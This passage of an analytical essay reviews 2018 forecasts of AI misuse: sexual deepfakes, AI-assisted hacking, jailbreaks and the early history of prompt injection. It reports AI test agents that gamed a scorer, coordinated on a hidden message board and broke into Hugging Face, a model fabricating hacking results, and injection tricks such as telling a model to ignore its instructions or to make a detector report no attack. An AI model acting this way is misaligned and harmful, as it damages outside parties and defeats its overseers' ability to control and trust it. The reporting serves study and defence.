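Kapoor and Narayanan point out that realism matters more in fraud than in politics. A finance worker has good reason to doubt an unusual request for money, but a familiar face on the screen can overcome that doubt. Voters who share a video because it fits their opinions have little doubt to begin with. This may be why criminals benefited from better forgeries while propagandists could make do with crude ones.

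### Women and girls as the main victims

In 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection software, searched for deepfake videos online and found 14,678. According to its report, *The State of Deepfakes*, 96 percent were non-consensual pornography, and the four largest websites devoted to such videos had over 134 million views. The percentage may be slightly high, since a website that advertises its deepfakes is easier to find than a forgery passed off as real. It also does not measure how much damage each video did. Even so, two years after the first face-swaps, sexual abuse was by far the most common documented use of the technology.

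The tools then became easier to use on people with few photographs online. A "nudify" app takes an ordinary picture of a clothed person and generates a nude one. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used such an app on pictures of local schoolgirls. More than 20 girls came forward, the youngest aged 11. Neither of the 2018 forecasts had made schoolchildren a central concern, although the video one man made of a girl from his high school was an early hint.

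In January 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok had its own account on X, so users could create and share the images in the same place. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok produced such images even when users said the person had not consented. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts Grok's output at millions of images but gives no source, so the scale is less certain than the episode itself.

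Politicians were among the targets. Grok users made fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. A 2026 study by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, linked 50 of the European Parliament's 720 members, about 7 percent, to deepfake pornography. The 2018 forecasts had expected forgers to target politicians, but mostly by making them appear to say things they had not said.

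Chesney and Citron had also predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would probably be female, because this was already true of cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography. They described the likely psychological damage and pointed out that employers who searched for a victim's name might find the video. They also quoted Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, who said the technology would let the world's worst misogynist do whatever he wanted.

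Journalists gave similar warnings early on. Samantha Cole, who had helped track down the original Reddit user, complained in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) that media coverage had focused on possible political hoaxes rather than on the women being harmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (January 2019) reported that creators were taking ordinary women's photographs from the web.

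The criticism that forecasters misjudged the main victims therefore applies to Brundage and colleagues but not to Chesney and Citron. Those who identified the victims correctly looked at who was already suffering from older forms of online abuse, so they didn't need to estimate how fast the technology would improve. Their warnings came after the first harm but years before the school cases and Grok, when there was still time to act.

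### The response

Reddit and several pornography sites began removing deepfakes within a few months of the first videos. Brundage and colleagues thought the removals had probably slowed the spread of deepfakes somewhat, at least among less skilled users.

The law moved more slowly. Chesney and Citron had opposed a general ban on deepfakes, because much digital editing is harmless and the US Constitution protects some false speech, but they thought narrow bans on harmful uses were possible. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 follows that approach. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people, real or AI-made, without their consent, and since May 2026 has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

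Britain relies on its Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, warned companies on 9 September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It had opened an investigation into X over the Grok images in January. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had complied with the law. Grok's developer had by then blocked British users of the standalone Grok service from generating pornographic content.

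The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says that companies may not sell systems that are designed for this purpose or that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The second rule matters for general-purpose products such as Grok, which have many legitimate uses. People who use a system to make such material also break the law, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement.

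Companies that violate the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

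The ban took effect nine years and one month after the Reddit forum opened. Enforcement is still patchy. Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

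## Cyberattacks with AI, forecast in 2018

The 2018 report on malicious use that described fraud by video call also made forecasts about hacking, based on an argument about attackers' labour. An attacker with limited labour has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each of them well. Ordinary phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or a colleague to get money or passwords, reaches huge numbers of people but nearly always fails. *Spear phishing* uses a message written for one person and works more often, but someone skilled has to pick the target, study their contacts and write something plausible.

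An attack is worth making if p × v > c, where p is the chance of success, v is the attacker's gain from success, and c is the cost of preparing the attack. Suppose a tailored message takes €100 of skilled labour and works one time in 20. Then only victims worth more than €2,000 are worth attacking. If software can prepare the same message for 10 cents, that threshold falls to €2. Brundage and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the formula, and expected attackers to go after victims who previously would not have been worth the effort.

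They made three main forecasts about hacking:

- Attackers would send tailored phishing messages in bulk, perhaps without speaking the victim's language.
- Software would learn from past flaws in computer code to find new ones, and would write the code to exploit them.
- AI would take over more of the hacking itself, including work that no human team could do by hand. They thought such tools might eventually outperform human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time".

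In 2018, the evidence that AI could aid cyberattacks came from researchers. The security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links. In 2016, the US military research agency DARPA had held a contest between programs that attacked each other while defending themselves, but the winner did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they expected one soon. They cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI attacks within 12 months. They also warned that such attacks would be hard to recognise, because people can rarely tell from a phishing email whether a person or a program wrote it.

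### Six quiet years

In February 2024, six years after the report, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described research with OpenAI on how known hacking groups were using language models. Virtualization Review (2024) quotes its conclusion that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". The two companies had not seen any particularly novel attacks. Later that month, Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2024) reported that attackers were looking to AI for help with researching victims, writing code and working in foreign languages. It also reported that the research had found no significant attacks using the models the companies monitored closely.

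An attacker who ran a freely available model on their own computer would not have appeared in that research. But tests of the models suggest that attackers had little to gain from more ambitious uses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. The quiet years were therefore most likely the result of weak models rather than good preparation by defenders. Most of the Black Hat respondents apparently expected attacks years too early, unless those attacks went unnoticed.

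### AI does most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

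People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw and prepare to exploit it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. At its busiest, Claude sent several requests per second, faster than any human hacker could.

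Brundage and colleagues had predicted that AI would save attackers labour and let them work faster than humans can. They had also predicted that AI would let more people carry out such attacks, but this case doesn't show that, because the group was already well resourced. Anthropic's view that less experienced groups could now do the same is also a forecast, though a plausible one, since the operation relied mostly on freely available hacking tools.

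Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which limited how much labour they saved. Most of what is publicly known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which sees only how people use its own models. Two of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 report. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these capabilities to develop, but that how quickly they did so stood out.

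AISI measured how quickly models were improving. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The results therefore show that models can take over small, poorly protected networks once they have access, but not that they can take over well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

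AISI also estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks, but at an 80 percent success rate rather than METR's 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes of an expert's work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, which means nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

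AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the test was too easy to measure the limits of their abilities. The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, since leaving out any single model still gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra, then unreleased, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the threshold in its own safety framework that calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general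 goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI graded its own model, and the attacks happened only in tests, but they show a program doing what the second 2018 forecast described.

### Right about the method, early on the date

The earliest solid evidence for each forecast came after February 2023, when the report's five-year horizon for the technology ended.

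| 2018 forecast | Early evidence of real use | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, tailored phishing | February 2024: attackers look to language models for help with researching victims and foreign languages | 6 years | Right about the method; scale unknown |
| Automated discovery of flaws | September 2025: Claude finds and exploits flaws in real targets | 7½ years | Right, but later than the horizon |
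| Attacks beyond human labour | September 2025: about 30 targets, several requests per second | 7½ years | Right about the method; few successes |

The horizon applied only to what would be technically possible, and by that test the phishing forecast was on time. By February 2023, anyone could use a chatbot that wrote fluent, personalised messages in many languages. Autonomous hacking came later than forecast, since models could still barely manage beginner-level tasks in 2024. All three forecasts came true within the "five to ten years" that Ó hÉigeartaigh had mentioned, but that window was too wide to help a company decide when to spend money on defences.

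No documented AI attack has so far come close to the scale of the report's most dramatic cyber scenario, in which criminals use AI to keep finding new flaws for a piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) to exploit. The ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays a similar point from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster but weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals take time to adopt new tools and companies restrict access to their most capable models.

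### The break-in at Hugging Face

All the attacks in the 2018 report involve a person or organisation that wants to undermine someone else's security. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. An agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

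OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

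According to OpenAI, some agents in training could not reach files they needed for their tasks, so in May they began leaving requests for one another on a shared internal service. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, while the managers responsible for security incidents still did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

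A new message board appeared the day after testing resumed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face login details that it had found exposed on the internet. Agents broke into the company's systems the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

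The two reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, which is a simple case of gaming a test. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and conclude that this seems to have been the main reason for the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked.

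Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going when they could already produce the answers. It also draws on the agents' written reasoning and messages. But there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. On either explanation, the agents broke in because they were trying to pass a test.

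Early press coverage made the agents seem more innocent than they were. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. During the wider effort to fool the scorer, some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

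OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Other evidence suggests that the underlying behaviour was not isolated. When OpenAI later simulated similar conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

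### An intruder without a criminal

Brundage and colleagues did not foresee this kind of attack, but they had not tried to, because their report set accidents aside. They mentioned that AI systems can have badly designed goals, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but treated this as a weakness that attackers could exploit, not as something that could make an AI system attack others on its own.

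Writers on loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to restrain an AI system, had described this general kind of attack earlier. Eighteen years before the Hugging Face break-in, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines to copy itself and gain resources if it were designed without special precautions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an AI confined to a secure computer might escape by exploiting security flaws.

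Their accounts of the cause fit less well. Omohundro reasoned that more resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system will seek both. The agents at OpenAI were mainly seeking information about a scoring program. The 2016 warning that agents might tamper with their scoring is closer to this motive, but it did not cover attacks on an outside company. Bostrom was also writing about a machine far more intelligent than people, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. Even Cotra, who had just spent days investigating the incident, called it "absolutely wild" in a post for Planned Obsolescence and discussed what had surprised her.

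Forecasters who studied misuse correctly expected AI to become good at hacking, but they assumed that a hostile person would direct it. The scenarios of those who studied loss of control did not require a hostile person, but usually involved a far more powerful machine. A cyberattack turned out to require only a model that was good at hacking and trying hard to pass a test.

Assuming that the danger comes from users also affects how a company tests its models. A company that wants to find out what a criminal could do with a model has reason to switch off the safeguards, but this also removes a layer of protection against the model itself. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Its plan for Astra now covers both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, including during development.

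## Jailbreaks of chat models and the warnings from adversarial machine learning

The cyber safeguards that OpenAI switched off before the Hugging Face break-in normally keep users from misusing a model. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People were jailbreaking ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. Researchers had by then been publishing ways to fool neural networks for almost a decade. Whether they should have seen jailbreaks coming depends on how much of that research on pictures also applies to conversation.

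### A 3 that a computer reads as a 7

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, get it wrong. Biggio, Corona and colleagues described a way to make them in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017. One of their targets was a program that recognised handwritten digits. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they altered a 3 so that the program reliably read it as a 7, although people could still plainly see a 3.

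That program was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* described the same weakness in neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. It suggested that an adversarial example might lie close to virtually every image in a test set, even though such examples would almost never occur by chance.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. The simplest linear classifier multiplies the brightness xᵢ of each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so its score is Σwᵢxᵢ. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever pushes the score the right way. The score then moves by

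ε Σ|wᵢ|

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, if every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 8/255 (about 3 percent), the attacker moves the score by 2.46. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.09. This is why a network can cope with random noise but still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that the same altered inputs often fooled networks with different designs and training data. An attacker could therefore develop these inputs on one model and use them against another.

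### More than fifty broken defences

Researchers proposed many defences over the following years and often tested them only against existing attacks. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker studies the defence and then works around it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites work from 2018 and 2020 in which adaptive attacks got past over 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues.

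That number is not a failure rate, because researchers chose which defences to attack and had more reason to publish when they succeeded. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but the proof doesn't cover larger changes. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness to small changes as largely unsolved. Anyone who knew this record in 2022 had good reason to distrust a defence that nobody had seriously tried to break.

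### From pictures to refusals

The argument that jailbreaks were predictable has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks make mistakes on inputs that an attacker chooses.
2. A chat model's refusals are behaviour that a neural network learned in training.
3. Therefore an attacker can choose inputs that the model should refuse but doesn't.

By 2022, the evidence for the first premise was overwhelming for images but less clear for text. The standard attack on an image classifier calculates which small change to each pixel would help most. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker has to swap whole words or characters, and Rando and colleagues describe automated searches for such swaps as extremely inefficient. A careful reader of the literature might therefore have expected language models to be harder to fool than image classifiers. But spammers had long evaded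 filters by changing their wording. This is one of the field's oldest problems, and Rando and colleagues cite work on it from 2004.

The second premise was true of ChatGPT, which was trained to refuse through fine-tuning and RLHF. It is less true of current products, because developers now add input and output filters and monitors that check for harmful answers. Many of these additions are also neural networks, so the first premise applies to them. But an attacker has to get past all of them at once, and the company can close the attacker's account in the meantime.

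Some researchers think refusals should be easier to protect than image recognition, because a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but never give that label to a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in so many forms that it is still hard to define what a model must never say, let alone test that it never says it.

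The conclusion holds, but it is weak. Inputs that defeat refusal probably exist, but we can't infer from this how much time or skill it takes to find one. An attack that takes a specialist a month and one that takes a teenager ten minutes would both confirm the conclusion, even though a company would prepare for them very differently.

### Ordinary sentences from ordinary users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' successful jailbreaks in a post called *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. The users had typed ordinary sentences, with no mathematics and no access to the model's inner workings.

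Research on adversarial attacks had mostly studied small changes to images. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. An attack on an image classifier therefore counts only if the picture still shows what it showed before, so researchers allowed only small changes, which they could also measure. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything at all, because bomb-making instructions are dangerous however the user phrased the request. The restriction to small changes thus excluded the kind of attack that people would use on chatbots. Some researchers knew the restriction was artificial. Rando and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and others for the point that small perturbations were only a simplified stand-in for real attacks.

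In 2023, after the jailbreaks had appeared, *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered an explanation suited to chat models. It proposed two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions but also to refuse some requests, and an input can set these aims against each other. The second is that safety training generalises less widely than capability. A model learns to understand a very wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand a request that its safety training did not prepare it for.

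The work on altered digits has no close counterpart to competing objectives, because an image classifier is trained for only one task. The second cause resembles a separate early warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt also co-wrote, that behavior a robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. Research on adversarial examples therefore predicted that refusals would fail but explained only part of the reason.

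It also failed to anticipate where the defences would be used. In the laboratory, a broken defence usually did little more than embarrass whoever had published it. With ChatGPT, a kind of defence with a poor record became the main safeguard on a product for the general public. That record had been public for years, but developers mostly added the layers of filters and monitors around the best-protected models after the first jailbreaks.

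### Harder to define and harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that the problem has become worse with language models. Anyone can check whether a classifier mistook a 3 for a 7, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless to a criminal. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while making the same mistakes as the judge.

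People still find stronger attacks on chat models than automated programs do, which is the reverse of what happens with image models. A developer therefore can't learn how badly a chat model might fail just by running a program. Instead, developers train models against attacks they already know about. Companies also update their models without saying so, so an outside researcher may be unable to repeat last month's test.

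Outsiders exposed the 50 broken defences for image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts fewer such checks on language models, because running the models is expensive and current attacks are inefficient. A new defence could therefore go unbroken only because attacking it costs too much.

The opposing view is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that the average attack may now fail more often, but they doubt that the worst case has improved much. The worst case matters most when a single successful attack could do great damage.

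Industry has begun to work on the definition. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, was asking for comments on a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives 0 to 3 points for each of four qualities: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak that offers only what an attacker could already get elsewhere scores 0 on it. The scale is more useful than a count of non-refusals, but it covers only one kind of harm, and the Forum advises against relying on the draft for now.

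### What current safeguards withstand

The most systematic official assessment is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers pose as attackers and look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests. They found one for every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute was still finding major safety gaps in every leading model.

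Breaking a model can take much more work than it used to. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the second. But biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them.

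FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software combined known attacks into several hundred thousand prompts and tested them on the models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one that worked in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its software would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

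FAR.AI relied on automated attacks and AISI on human experts, who are still better at finding jailbreaks, so the good results for Fable 5 and Sol don't contradict AISI's record. AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

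On 12 June 2026, a few weeks before FAR.AI published, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. The Decoder reports that a jailbreak had prompted the ban. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Nothing in the work on altered digits suggested that one successful attack might lead a company to withdraw its best model from all its customers for more than two weeks.

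A high refusal rate can also give false reassurance, because attackers can keep trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but persistence seems to help. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

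AISI argues that by making the most capable models hard to misuse, safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models with the same abilities spread. That time is limited, because anyone can download an *open-weight* model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors. The most pessimistic reading of the 2013 research is already correct for these models.

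### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker typically plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for a user, who is usually the victim. The pranksters who disrupted the GPT-3 Twitter bot in 2022 were a borderline case, since they were users of a sort. Their attack was a prompt injection because it overrode the operator's instructions, not a refusal that OpenAI had trained into the model.

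Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. Refusal training targets requests that are dangerous in themselves, whereas a prompt injection may ask for something routine, such as sending an email, that is harmful only because a stranger ordered it. A model that refused every dangerous request could still obey the stranger, because language models don't firmly separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports on the two separately and claims that Astra resists both much better than Sol did.

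## Prompt injection, found after language models were already in products

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The earliest known report that a stranger could take over a GPT-3 product by typing an instruction dates from May 2022. Developers therefore built on GPT-3 for almost two years without a name for the hazard or any defence against it.

### Two authors, one stream of text

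A developer can sell a translation service based on GPT-3 without training a model. As Willison explained in September 2022, the developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into Spanish, and the program attaches whatever the customer types. GPT-3 normally returns the customer's text in Spanish, but if the customer types an order, as Goodside did to get his taunt, GPT-3 may follow it instead of translating it.

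Let s be the operator's instruction and u the customer's text, which includes an order to ignore that instruction. The program joins them into one sequence, su, and the model computes p(next token | su). Nothing in this formula records where s ends and u begins, so the model would compute the same probabilities if the operator had typed the whole sequence. The customer's order, which comes later in the sequence, can therefore cancel the operator's instruction.

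Programmers tried several fixes within days, all of which added more text to the same stream. Goodside warned in the operator's text that the input might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still printed the taunt. He then proposed putting the customer's text in quotation marks, in a fixed data format. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with an input that looked like a finished translation followed by a new instruction. Others suggested using a second model to detect attacks, so Marco Buono wrote an input that also told the detector to report no attack, and it reported none.

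The attack didn't always work. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) tested six wordings of Goodside's trick. Four produced the taunt, and GPT-3 translated the other two into French. All four successful wordings included the word "translate", which suggests that an injected instruction works better when it resembles the task. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) reported success rates of up to 58.6 percent for attacks that replaced the operator's goal, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

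### A private email, a public question and a prank

Preamble, a start-up that sells AI safety tools, says it found the flaw first. According to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble says it sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. It published the report on 22 September, when the attack was already well known and a security company could benefit commercially from having found it first.

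Some of this account has outside support. On 5 September, a week before the publicity began, Preamble staff and a Tufts University researcher posted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They had told GPT-3 to ignore its previous instructions and put an item in the wrong category. They mentioned that they had reported the vulnerability to OpenAI, but not when. Selvi, who works at the security firm NCC Group, also credits Preamble with the May report, but cites Preamble's own page. There is therefore good evidence of a report before September, but the evidence for the date of 3 May is Preamble's own statement and the emails it published.

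That same month, a user called @himbodhisattva raised the idea publicly, asking on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. The user suggested making the task appear complete to the model, then asking it to repeat its original instructions. Willison's post made the name "prompt injection" popular, but he has since credited the name to @himbodhisattva.

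Four months later, somebody did almost exactly this to the remote-work bot on Twitter. The attacker's tweet included a fake reply from the bot, followed by a request for its initial instructions, which the bot revealed. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried the exploit and that the bot shut down late on the day the attacks began.

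The public question of 13 May therefore qualifies as a dated record, and it correctly described both the kind of hazard and its cause. But hardly anyone who ran a GPT-3 product would have seen it. OpenAI was better able to act because it had Preamble's email, yet GPT-3 still followed injected instructions in September. Security researchers often report a flaw privately so that the manufacturer can fix it before criminals find out. Here nobody had a reliable fix, and secrecy kept the news from operators who could have limited what their bots were able to do.

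Even Willison, who worried that he didn't know how to stop the attack, expected it to do limited damage in many of the products then available. He told Ars Technica that if only the user sees a tool's output, an injection probably doesn't matter much beyond an embarrassing screenshot. This was reasonable as long as the user was also the attacker.

### Instructions planted for someone else's assistant

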